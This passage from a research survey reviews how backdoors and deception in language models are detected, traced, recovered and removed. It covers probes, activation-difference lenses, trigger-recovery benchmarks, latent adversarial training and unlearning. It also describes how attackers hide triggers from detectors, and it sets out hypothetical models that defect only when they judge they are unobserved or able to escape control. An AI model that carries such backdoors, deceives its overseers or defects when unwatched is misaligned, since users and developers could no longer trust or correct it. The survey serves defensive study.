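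The same paper compares insertion methods more directly, using two backdoors that both make the model mislabel sentiment. One was inserted by LoRA finetuning and the other by weight editing, in which an attacker changes selected weights directly. Mahmoud and colleagues had identified five sparse autoencoder features that changed strongly in at least two of three other backdoors. Adding any one of these features to prompts without the trigger produced the wrong label 65 to 91 percent of the time in the LoRA model, but only 10 to 30 percent in the edited model. The best feature for suppressing the backdoor reduced its success by 96 percent in the LoRA model and 42 percent in the edited model.

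If the features reflected only the behaviour, the insertion method shouldn't matter this much. The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that weight editing only partly uses the mechanism that the other backdoors share. The two models could also differ in how strong their backdoors are, so one pair can't establish the cause. The comparison is still useful because it holds the behaviour roughly fixed and varies how the model acquired it.

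### Lies that no trigger sets off

Researchers have also tested related probes on deception not tied to a trigger. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in situations where the model deceived spontaneously, for example about insider trading. Later papers cite this as a case in which probes generalized.

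Other results are less encouraging. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) used linear probes to flag deceptive answers in the data for preference training. The probes raised far more false alarms when they were trained on data from a different source than the answers they judged.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the detectors tested on Liars' Bench, a collection of different kinds of lie. The detectors often failed when researchers moved them from one kind of lie to another, particularly when the lie could not be identified from the transcript alone. These are the cases in which a probe of the activations would be most useful. The paper also cites evidence that linear probes can confuse lying with negation, and so work on "The sky is green" but fail on "The sky is not blue".

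Even a probe that detects spontaneous deception may not identify its cause. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* trained probes on both kinds of deception, steered with them, and found that the ability to detect deception does not always come with the ability to control it.

These results don't test Anthropic's recipe directly. The probes were trained on labelled examples of deception instead of a single yes/no question, and lying in one conversation is different from behaving well throughout training and defecting afterwards. Still, the results are a reason to take Anthropic's caveat seriously, because a detector that works on one kind of deception often fails on another.

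### An offset on unrelated text

A defection probe compares prompts within one model. Comparing a finetuned model with its original can reveal a different by-product of training, a shift that appears on all text, even text unrelated to the finetuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens to detect such a shift in models finetuned on a single subject.

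They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text through both models, recorded activations in the middle layer, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ) over all texts, for j = 1 to 5

Here hⱼ is the original model's activation at token j and h′ⱼ is the finetuned model's. Finetuning also changes the activations in ways that depend on the text, and averaging tends to cancel these changes out. Suppose every difference contains the same constant part of length 1, plus a part of length 10 that varies independently from text to text and averages to zero. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the varying part by a factor of 100, to about 0.1, and leaves the constant part at 1.

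The researchers used Patchscope to turn δ into words. They gave the finetuned model a prompt that repeats a few unrelated words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. They replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the predictions tend to be words for whatever the inserted vector represents. They did this with three sets of words, kept only the tokens that ranked high with all three, and used a language model to choose the scale that gave the most coherent list.

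For a small Gemma model finetuned on false advice about baking cakes, the top token at one position was "Culinary". For a Qwen model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the different kinds of model, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the finetuning. The average activations of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. Two other language models graded relevance more strictly, but δ still did better than these baselines.

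The second way to read δ is to steer with it. The researchers added it at every token while the finetuned model answered 20 ordinary requests, using the largest strength that kept the answers coherent. One request was for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With steering, the cat model's answer included a "cozy cat coffee", and the answer from a model trained on risky financial advice mentioned doubling one's returns. The researchers also compared answers with the finetuning data, and steering made the answers much more similar to that data for every organism they tested. They left the cat model out of this comparison because its data were only numbers.

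### What an agent could work out

Someone who knows that a model learned about cakes will easily see cakes in a list of tokens. To avoid this bias, Minder and colleagues had GPT-5 investigate without telling it anything about the finetuning. It received the tokens and the steered answers, and could ask both models a limited number of questions. A comparison agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and no information from the activations. Another language model, which was given the correct description of the finetuning, graded each agent's final description from 1 to 5.

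The test covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six gave hints about a secret word in a game, and one was the cat model.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

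An agent could earn a grade of 2 just by naming the rough subject of the false documents or noticing that a model gave advice in an odd way. The 91 percent therefore means that the agent usually found the broad area of the finetuning, while the 30 percent is closer to how often it understood what the model had learned. The agent did much better than the comparison agent on both measures. Its advantage was smallest on the word game, because those models' responses make it obvious that they are playing.

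For ten false-fact models, the researchers also compared the finetuned chat model with the pretrained model from before any chat training. The agent did about as well, even though the difference then included everything chat training had changed. Full finetuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA, so the trace isn't peculiar to low-rank updates.

After broad training, by contrast, δ was no more informative than the baselines when the researchers compared the pretrained and chat versions of three ordinary models. The one exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where a grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, including phrases such as "under the condition". The null result may partly reflect how hard it is to define a trace of chat training. The developers' data weren't available, so the grader worked from another chat dataset and a generic description.

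Vision-language models trained on biomedical, food or satellite images gave intermediate results. Their traces barely registered on the token and steering measures, but an agent that saw the traces and asked no questions still did better than the comparison agent with 50 questions. The strength of the trace seems to depend on how similar the training examples are, with no sharp line between narrow and broad finetuning.

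### Testing for overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspect that the offset is a form of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned something that helps only on its training data and makes it worse on other text. If all the finetuning documents are about cakes, a constant push towards cakes makes every one of them easier to predict. The same push would make a news report harder to predict, but the finetuning data contains no news reports, so training doesn't correct it.

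They tested this by removing the offset from the finetuned model and measuring its loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. On each text, they ran both models and replaced only the part of the finetuned activation that lies along δ:

h̃ = h′ − [(h′ − h) · δ / |δ|²] δ

The new activation h̃ matches the original model's activation along δ and the finetuned model's in every other direction. This removes less than ablation, which would also remove whatever the original model represented along δ. If the offset is overfitting, the replacement should raise the loss on the finetuning data and lower it on ordinary text.

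The researchers also needed a baseline for how much harm such a replacement does in any direction. They used 64 differences between the original model's activations from pairs of random tokens. Random vectors would have been too easy a comparison, since later layers may ignore most of them.

They tried this on three small models, averaging over three sets of false facts. In all three models, the loss on the finetuning documents rose clearly more than the baseline, so the models were using the offset to predict those documents. In the Qwen and Llama models, the loss on ordinary text fell, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

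In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but the baseline directions raised it by a similar amount, so the rise is not clear evidence against overfitting. The researchers think finetuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that inserting the original model's values along any direction was disruptive. The experiment cannot show whether this disruption hid a small benefit from removing the offset or there was no benefit, so the evidence that the offset hurts performance on ordinary text comes from two other models.

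The test also measures how well the models predict documents, which doesn't show whether they would still state the false facts as true. A model might use the offset to predict words about baking and store the false claim about oven temperature elsewhere. Removing the offset could then make the documents harder to predict without changing the model's answers about oven temperature.

The researchers tried to block the offset by projecting out the five δ vectors at every step of a new finetuning run. Much of the offset remained in all three models, and the agent did noticeably worse on only one of them.

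### Mixing in ordinary text

If the offset exists because nothing in the training data penalises it, adding ordinary text should weaken it. Because the offset is present on every text, training on even unrelated text can penalise it, whereas the contrastive clean data that create a trigger have to resemble the poisoned examples.

Minder and colleagues finetuned models on the same 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with different amounts of web text, up to 80,000 samples. Adding just 4,000 samples substantially reduced the trace. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was better than 2. With twice as much web text as documents, steered text was hardly closer to the finetuning data than the baseline, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. Removing the offset from these models also affected their predictions of the finetuning documents only about half as much as in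 models trained on the documents alone, even though they had trained for three times as many steps.

The models also believed the false facts less, as measured by multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task in which they judged which of two accounts was more likely to be true. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of web text reduced the trace to the baseline, but it also reduced belief in the false facts. Training Qwen on fewer documents had the same two effects. For Llama, it is therefore hard to know how much of the trace disappeared because the training was more varied and how much because the model learned less. The loss of belief was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that the trace is at least partly separable from what the model learned.

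Experiments on emergent misalignment give further evidence of this. The team finetuned models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, with and without unrelated chat data. The chat data weakened the trace, but agents using the trace still did better than the best agent without it. The misalignment persisted, and it varied much more with the subject of the bad advice than with the presence of chat data. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in helpful chats nearly eliminated misalignment on standard questions, but they used different models and data, and helpful chats made up four fifths of the examples in their main experiment.

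These experiments provide stronger evidence of a training artefact than Anthropic could offer for its probes, because the researchers varied the training and measured the trace and the behaviour separately. The mechanism is still unexplained, and the mixing experiment that measured drawbacks covered only false facts in very small models.

### How realistic are the model organisms?

Many researchers use narrowly finetuned models as stand-ins for models whose unusual behaviour arose in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues argue that these stand-ins are too easy a test. A narrowly finetuned model carries a strong sign of its training on every text, while training on many kinds of data appears to leave weaker and more scattered changes. A tool could do well on the stand-ins by finding that sign and then fail on a production model. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into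 the finetuning data while checking that the model still has the intended property.

The constant offset may partly explain Delta-Crosscoder's perfect record, since its ten organisms were of the same four kinds as these 33. The argument applies much less to the Gaperon experiments. Those backdoors entered the model during pretraining, among large amounts of ordinary text, and the researchers compared real triggers with fake ones in the same model. An offset present on every prompt cancels out in such a comparison.

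Adding the same vector to every activation also cannot improve how well Anthropic's probes separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts, because it raises or lowers all of a probe's values equally. The artefact that Anthropic suspected is an exaggerated difference between two groups of prompts. Mixing in unrelated text might not reduce that difference, because such text doesn't train the model to bring the two groups closer together. A model organism could therefore lack the shared shift and still have the exaggerated difference.

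None of the 33 organisms has a trigger, so these experiments also don't show what the lens would find in a backdoored model. A change that occurs only with the trigger doesn't affect an average over texts without the trigger. Training on the clean examples used to insert a backdoor would also penalise any constant push towards the bad behaviour, but not necessarily a push towards a subject that the clean and poisoned examples share. In a sleeper agent trained mainly on programming tasks, the lens might show that the finetuning involved code without revealing anything about the vulnerabilities or the year that triggers them.

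Someone checking a downloaded model for a planted backdoor has good reason to look for traces of insertion, since a real attacker may also have finetuned on narrow data. A trace would be only a reason to investigate further, because a harmless model finetuned on recipes should also produce "Culinary". The same trace is a confound when testing whether a detector would catch a model that became deceptive without poisoned data, so the detector's success on model organisms that contain the trace should count as weaker evidence.

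## Recovering a trigger and removing a backdoor

Traces of narrow finetuning can show roughly what a model was trained on, but not which prompts will make it misbehave. Trigger recovery, or trigger reconstruction, starts from a known or suspected behaviour and looks for the inputs that training tied to it. This is harder than detecting that a model is abnormal, and harder than finding just any input that produces the behaviour, since a jailbreak can do that.

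### Working back from the response

In a 2025 progress report on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers from a model's activations. They chose semantic triggers, which depend on meaning, because these more closely resemble the cues that might set off misbehaviour nobody planted, such as a sign that oversight is weak. A model also probably has to represent a concept like "fruit" before it can respond to it, so an investigator can look for that representation.

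They finetuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the trigger. They changed only the second half of the network so that a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model would still fit the earlier layers.

| Model | Trigger | Subject of the fixed reply | Reply without trigger | Reply with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Anything related to fruit | Disliking fruit | 1% | 91% |
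| Snow and fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | Snow and fruit not mixing | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology | Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | Not using pseudoscience | 0% | 91% |

The simplest method needs only prompts that don't contain the trigger. The researchers computed g, the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probability of the backdoor reply, and averaged it over these prompts. They then scored every autoencoder feature by how far its direction d points the same way:

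score = g · d

A feature scores highly if strengthening it slightly would make the reply more likely. A second method learns a steering vector δ that minimizes

−log p(reply | prompt, δ) + a penalty on the size of δ

In the version that worked best, δ had to be a weighted sum of feature directions, and the penalty favoured using only a few of them. The researchers then looked at what the most heavily weighted features represented. They also searched for any vector with a large effect on later layers, without using the known reply, but this didn't reliably find the triggers.

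On the fruit model, the two features with the highest scores concerned fruit and harvests. They still ranked highest when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer", so the method did not depend on the reply mentioning fruit. On the second model, the highest-scoring features first concerned snow, then fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The learned vector's top three features included ones for both snow and fruit.

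The astrology model was a blind test. Hua built it and told Qin only the fixed reply. Qin's search produced a shortlist of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with email and medical conditions. Qin used the shortlist to write prompts that combined these subjects in different ways, checked which ones produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology with language that sounds like divination. However, the reply was about pseudoscience, which was already a strong hint about the trigger.

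The same methods failed in two more realistic cases. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers tried to recover "peanuts" from a warning against eating bananas, but the highest-scoring features concerned food safety, thunderstorms and programming syntax, among other things. The other case was an ordinary Llama model with no extra finetuning. The researchers tried to recover "Mars" from the reply "Phobos and Deimos". At one of the three layers they tried, the top ten features included one for Martian minerals, along with features for killing, clothing and waste.

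In both cases, the learned vectors did produce the target reply. Some of the vectors in the banana model also made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, although no peanut feature ranked highly. An investigator who read those answers might have guessed the trigger, so the attempt failed partly because it relied on the features to interpret the vectors.

### Why a vector can miss the trigger

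A vector can produce the behaviour without resembling the trigger because the behaviour depends on how the vector affects later layers. Suppose those layers give the backdoor reply when the activations move far enough along a direction w of length 1. The trigger adds a vector t, also of length 1, whose cosine with w is 0.2, so it moves the activations 0.2 along w. The vector 0.2w has the same effect with a fifth of the length. A search that penalizes length will therefore select 0.2w over t, although the cosine between them is only 0.2. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the part of w perpendicular to t can overlap slightly with hundreds of features unrelated to the trigger.

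Restricting the search to a few features helps only if a small set of them both represents the trigger and sets off the behaviour. Such a set may not exist, since some of the near-perfect trigger detectors that Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon gave little control over the output. Qin and colleagues had not checked whether steering with Mars features could make Llama name the moons, so the search may have been unable to find the answer they wanted. They also point out that a model might word its banana warning differently from the reply they supplied, which would make that reply a poor target.

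The researchers had stopped this line of research by the time they published, and they regard the results as a proof of concept. The successes are weak evidence about real backdoors, because training a model to give a fixed reply may create a simpler mechanism than training it to change its behaviour more generally.

### A benchmark of planted triggers

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery on about 800 backdoored models, made from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in an earlier LessWrong post that a defender has to know the behaviour, because otherwise every harmless instruction that changes a model's output would look like a backdoor.

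The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, giving very negative answers, and disparaging Elon Musk. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase that gives the year as 2027, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. In the Musk models, any discussion of Musk was the trigger.

Some of the backdoors hardly worked. The strongest negative-sentiment backdoor succeeded on 85 percent of triggered prompts in Qwen3-4B but on only 5 percent in OLMo-3-7B and 8 percent in Llama-3.3-70B. Finding no trigger in the last two models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method failed.

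The simplest recovery method was a look-up over a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. The researchers inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This test is easier than a real audit because the researchers put the trigger on the list and inserted it at the position used in training. A defender could try every single token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase. Even when the planted trigger ranks first, many other candidates can produce the same behavior. In Qwen3-4B's safety classifier, 97 percent of the random candidates also flipped the label. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median unplanted token got the model to comply with 53 percent of harmful requests. The planted trigger ranked only 345th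 when Qwen3-4B had a backdoor for harmful requests.

Hughes and colleagues find this partly reassuring, because a model that so many tokens can jailbreak is obviously unfit to deploy. Poisoned models also scored up to 10 points higher or lower than clean finetunes on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But the defender in their setup has no clean finetune to compare with, so they could easily miss this difference.

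### Searching for any input that works

The researchers also used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard method for finding jailbreaks. It starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using gradients to find swaps that would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". GCG found working jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A variant that also pushed the activations away from refusal found more effective jailbreaks but still missed the trigger.

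This is unsurprising, because the search rewards any string that gets the model to comply. If thousands of strings do so, nothing directs the search towards the planted one. An earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, had similar results. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 0.16 there, roughly what the organizers got by sampling sentences at random.

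To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how each candidate affects the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals. Let B be the projection of an activation onto the refusal direction, x the input and θ the weights in the last few layers. The measure is based on a matrix of second derivatives:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

This describes how a small change in the input alters the sensitivity of B to each weight. The researchers took the largest singular value of M, called σ, and compared it with and without the candidate c:

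ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

When the model refuses a harmful request, σ is large. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ falls sharply, while a jailbreak lowers B without changing σ as much. Among the candidates that produced the behaviour at least 30 percent of the time, most of the unplanted tokens had a ρ above 0.8, and nearly all the planted triggers had a ρ below 0.8.

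In the post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan based on this idea recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for both versions of GCG. The 42 percent figure does not appear in the full paper. The comparison also favours the scan, which can succeed only if the trigger is already among its candidates, while GCG has to construct the trigger.

The evidence for the threshold is also weak. The paper plots one averaged point per model for the planted triggers, and it gives the threshold as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another. A stronger test would set the threshold in advance and apply it to new models.

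### The refusal direction

The post also compares the refusal direction in clean and backdoored models. The direction's length at each layer barely changed. Hughes and colleagues write that four of the six models matched their clean versions almost exactly, but they then list three in which the direction was slightly shorter in the middle layers of the backdoored versions. Whichever count is right, the difference was too small to use for detecting backdoors. They conclude that a backdoor against refusals and the model's own refusal direction seem to be unrelated.

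The unchanged refusal direction is consistent with the evidence from Gaperon, where language triggers act partly through attention heads that also handle ordinary language. The two experiments measured different things. Lasnier and colleagues compared the model's activations on real and fake triggers. The length of the refusal direction describes how strongly a model separates harmful from harmless requests, and there is little reason to expect a backdoor to change this on prompts without the trigger. A trigger could work by pushing activations along the direction without changing the direction itself, so an unchanged direction is compatible with both borrowing and a separate mechanism.

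In the curvature measurements, the triggers changed how the refusal readout depends on the weights, which suggests that they do act on refusal. Hughes and colleagues also tried penalizing any change in activations or outputs on clean prompts while inserting the backdoor. Backdoors against refusal then mostly failed, succeeding about 9 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent without the penalty. Most negative-sentiment backdoors still worked in the smaller models. Disabling refusal on triggered prompts may therefore require changes that also affect clean ones, even if those changes don't show up in the length of the refusal direction. Patching individual heads in the *ToxScreen* models, with and without the trigger, would test more directly whether these backdoors reuse existing circuits.

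### When there is no single trigger

Backdoors often have no single correct trigger, although trigger recovery assumes they do. The Biden models were trained on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and tested with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97 percent of the time, and had a ρ of only 0.14 to 0.22. The model seems to have learned a trigger closer to "prominent American politician". A curvature scan could find that category but not the names in the poisoned examples.

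*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that several backdoored models also gave harmful answers to words the attacker had not planted, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. A substitute word that reliably sets off the backdoor may be as useful to a defender as the original trigger. The difference still matters to researchers studying how insertion works, because the original was in the training data, while a substitute works only because the model generalized from that data.

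Broad triggers are also harder to find by sampling. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* lets a model write freely and relies on it to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorized. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set off the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The researchers' own method ranked this sample second, between two strings of numbers and arithmetic that were essentially noise.

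Distinctive tokens are easier to recover, and Khilar found them without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any finetuning of a given model tends to amplify many of the same tokens, so Khilar compares each score with the scores from a few clean finetunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The top token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

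Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases, which shared some of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers, and counted recovering a decoy as a miss. This partly addresses the problem with Petrowitsch and colleagues' rankings, which did not distinguish a trigger from a harmless string in the finetuning data. But after every scanned weight was restored to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. Khilar therefore describes the signal as a correlate of the trigger, not the mechanism. An attacker who penalized this signal during training hid the trigger from the method without weakening the backdoor, although this test covered only two backdoors at each penalty strength.

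### Removal with and without the trigger

A recovered trigger can make a backdoor much easier to remove. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The researchers used a recovered trigger to guide further training on 512 clean prompts. Across twelve groups of models, the backdoors' average success rate fell from 95 to 1 percent, with almost no change in the quality of ordinary answers.

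A defender who doesn't know the trigger can delete parts of the network, hoping to disable the backdoor before the model loses its other abilities. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads from models in their benchmark, the success of the refusal backdoors fell from about 21 to 10 percent, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This damage may also have made the models less able to write harmful answers, so the drop doesn't prove that the backdoor was in the deleted heads. Negative-sentiment backdoors were harder to remove. When the researchers pruned 90 percent of a model, its MMLU score fell to chance, while the measured success of the backdoor rose to between 61 and 81 percent.

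### Latent adversarial training

Another approach trains against the behaviour from inside the network. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the activations directly, which avoids the search for bad prompts that never found the sleeper agents' trigger. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version with two alternating steps:

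1. Find a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful response as likely as possible.
2. Keep δ in place and adjust the weights to make a harmless response more likely.

The size limit on δ restricts how far the activations can move. The property that defeats trigger recovery is less of a problem here, because δ only has to produce the bad behaviour through later computation that the trigger also uses, even if it doesn't reveal the trigger. If δ produces the behaviour through different computation, training may block that computation and leave the one the trigger uses intact.

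The researchers tested the method on five models that another group had backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a particular keyword. The defender knew roughly what the harmful answers looked like but not the keyword. A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer ones. For the keyword "SpyL4bb", the average score on triggered prompts was −6.95 before any defence, −1.27 after ordinary DPO, and 2.78 after DPO with LAT. LAT had its weakest result on "ILoveAppleJuice", raising the score from −4.59 to about 0. On prompts without the keyword, scores after DPO with LAT were close to those after ordinary DPO.

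Sheshadri and colleagues' evidence is too limited to support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by the sleeper agents. All five of their backdoors unlocked harmful answers, whereas Anthropic's models wrote insecure code or repeated a hostile phrase. Every model they tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on which layers they perturbed and by how much.

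They also acknowledge that they did not confirm whether LAT removes the circuitry behind a behaviour. Their experiments on making models forget hazardous knowledge suggest that some of the knowledge remains. Retraining on two examples, repeated up to 20 times, recovered an average of 60 percent of the lost performance when the unlearning methods included LAT, compared with 75 percent when they did not. They report no retraining test for the backdoors, so LAT may have only suppressed them, as pirate training suppressed the sleeper agents.

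LAT remains a plausible defence when the defender knows what the bad behaviour looks like. Researchers working on removal in 2026 still considered unknown backdoors an open problem.

### Unlearning one backdoor and losing others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether training a model to ignore one known trigger would also disable triggers that the defender doesn't know. They used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters. They planted eight backdoors in the Qwen and Llama models through continued pretraining. These switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Gaperon already had its French and German triggers, so the researchers added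 only the other six.

To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text in which 1 percent of the samples contained its trigger, followed by the normal continuation. They then tested all eight triggers. As a control, they trained on the same kind of text without triggers, and the backdoors survived, so any effect on the other backdoors came from unlearning a trigger and not from ordinary forgetting.

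In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also suppressed the French one, but unlearning the Bob trigger left it nearly unchanged. The fixed sentences were the most resistant, since unlearning other kinds of backdoor left them working almost every time. Unlearning a fixed sentence weakened some of those other backdoors, so the effect of unlearning can transfer mainly in one direction. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence depends on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change of style or language.

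In Gaperon 8B, unlearning either language trigger removed the other. Unlearning the lower-case trigger, which the researchers had added themselves, also weakened the language triggers from pretraining. This second result is the experiment's closest to a realistic defence, because the two groups of backdoors entered the model at different stages.

### Does transfer reveal a shared mechanism?

Bouger and colleagues propose that unlearning transfers when both removals change the model in similar ways. For each attention head and MLP, they measured how far removing a backdoor moved its activation at the last token, averaged over prompts that contained the target trigger. This gives one number per component. They then compared the removal of backdoor i with the removal of the target backdoor j:

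distance = Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the average shifts in one component, and the sum is over all components. Target backdoors tended to be weaker when the distance was smaller. The reported rank correlations were between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.721 in Gaperon 8B. A backdoor often kept working until the distance fell below some threshold, then quickly stopped working.

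These correlations are weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than they appear to be. The measure compares only the sizes of the shifts, not their directions, so two removals could change the same heads by the same amount in different ways. It also uses prompts that contain the target trigger. Once a model stops responding to that trigger, its activations will probably resemble those of a model trained directly to ignore it, whatever caused the change. A small distance could therefore result from successful transfer rather than cause it. Patching the shifted components from one model into another would be a better test.

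A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to ignore strings of three odd words in general, since all eight triggers had that form. To test this, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French trigger then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They caution that this pair had not shown strong transfer to begin with, so the test is inconclusive.

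### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

If unlearning transfers between backdoors, a defender could weaken an unknown backdoor by inserting a known one and then removing it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The unknown triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. They taught each model to comply with harmful requests containing a dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic", and then trained it to refuse those requests. This substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoors and preserved the quality of ordinary answers.

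Iwahana and colleagues first measured the average change in activations that each trigger caused. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. The similarity was often lower in the early layers, which would be expected if the model recognizes each trigger separately and then uses a shared mechanism to respond. But all these backdoors led to similar answers, and the researchers acknowledge that this may account for some of the similarity.

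In their main experiments, Iwahana and colleagues varied the trigger's form but not the behaviour, so their defender had to know what the unknown backdoor did. Bouger and colleagues varied the behaviour, and changed the trigger's form only in the emoji test. A defender who knows neither the trigger's form nor the behaviour would need unlearning to transfer across both differences at once, and only the emoji test comes close to checking this.

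## Does understanding insertion matter more than detecting triggers?

A defender who recovers one trigger has learned about one backdoor, but the model may have others, and training that seems to remove the backdoor may only suppress it. Results like these support the weak claim that detecting triggers is not enough. A stronger claim is that research on insertion deserves priority over research on detection, which includes recovering triggers from a model and flagging prompts that contain them.

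The argument for the strong claim combines points that different researchers have made for different purposes:

1. There are too many possible triggers to search, and ordinary models contain countless harmless conditional behaviours.
2. Detectors that work on planted backdoors may depend on how researchers planted them.
3. Harmful conditional behaviour can arise without anyone planting it.
4. Knowledge of how insertion works carries over to triggers nobody has seen.
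5. The same knowledge lets developers prevent backdoors by changing the data or the training.

### Too many triggers to search

As Khilar notes, anyone who wants to find a trigger by testing has to guess it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying each one once at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years. A trigger can also be a topic or a style.

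Some triggers are impossible for a tester to produce. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper described an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of a model that misbehaves only after it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large to factor with known methods. The model treats the factors as a sign that training ended long ago. Testers don't know the factors, so they can't write the prompt. Hughes and colleagues think that the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and that these would be much harder to defend against than triggers made of a few tokens.

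These arguments apply to searching through prompts, but a defender can also look inside the model. Casper himself points out that the RSA trigger is hard to find only for someone limited to inputs and outputs. Someone who examines the network might find the component that checks for the factors without knowing how training created it.

Steering could replace part of a trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has a chance to escape its developer's control and does not classify its situation as a test. Testers can write prompts that offer the chance, but the model may classify them as tests. If the testers find the direction in the model's activations that represents being tested, they can suppress it and see what the model does.

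A search that flags every change in a model's output will also flag harmless conditional behaviours. Research on insertion doesn't solve this problem, because a company that teaches its chatbot to give a fixed reply to a certain phrase may use the same kind of training examples as an attacker. The difference is whether the reply is harmful, and we can't determine that just from knowing how the model learned it.

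### Planted triggers as a test

Casper values planted triggers for testing interpretability tools because, as with any model organism, researchers know the right answer in advance. He describes finding a trojan as an interpretability problem and removing one as a robustness problem.

Casper and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea by planting triggers in image classifiers. The triggers were small patches pasted onto a picture, textures such as jelly beans applied to the whole picture, or ordinary objects such as a fork. On new images, the networks responded to the patches and textures about 80 percent of the time or more, but to some of the objects less than half the time.

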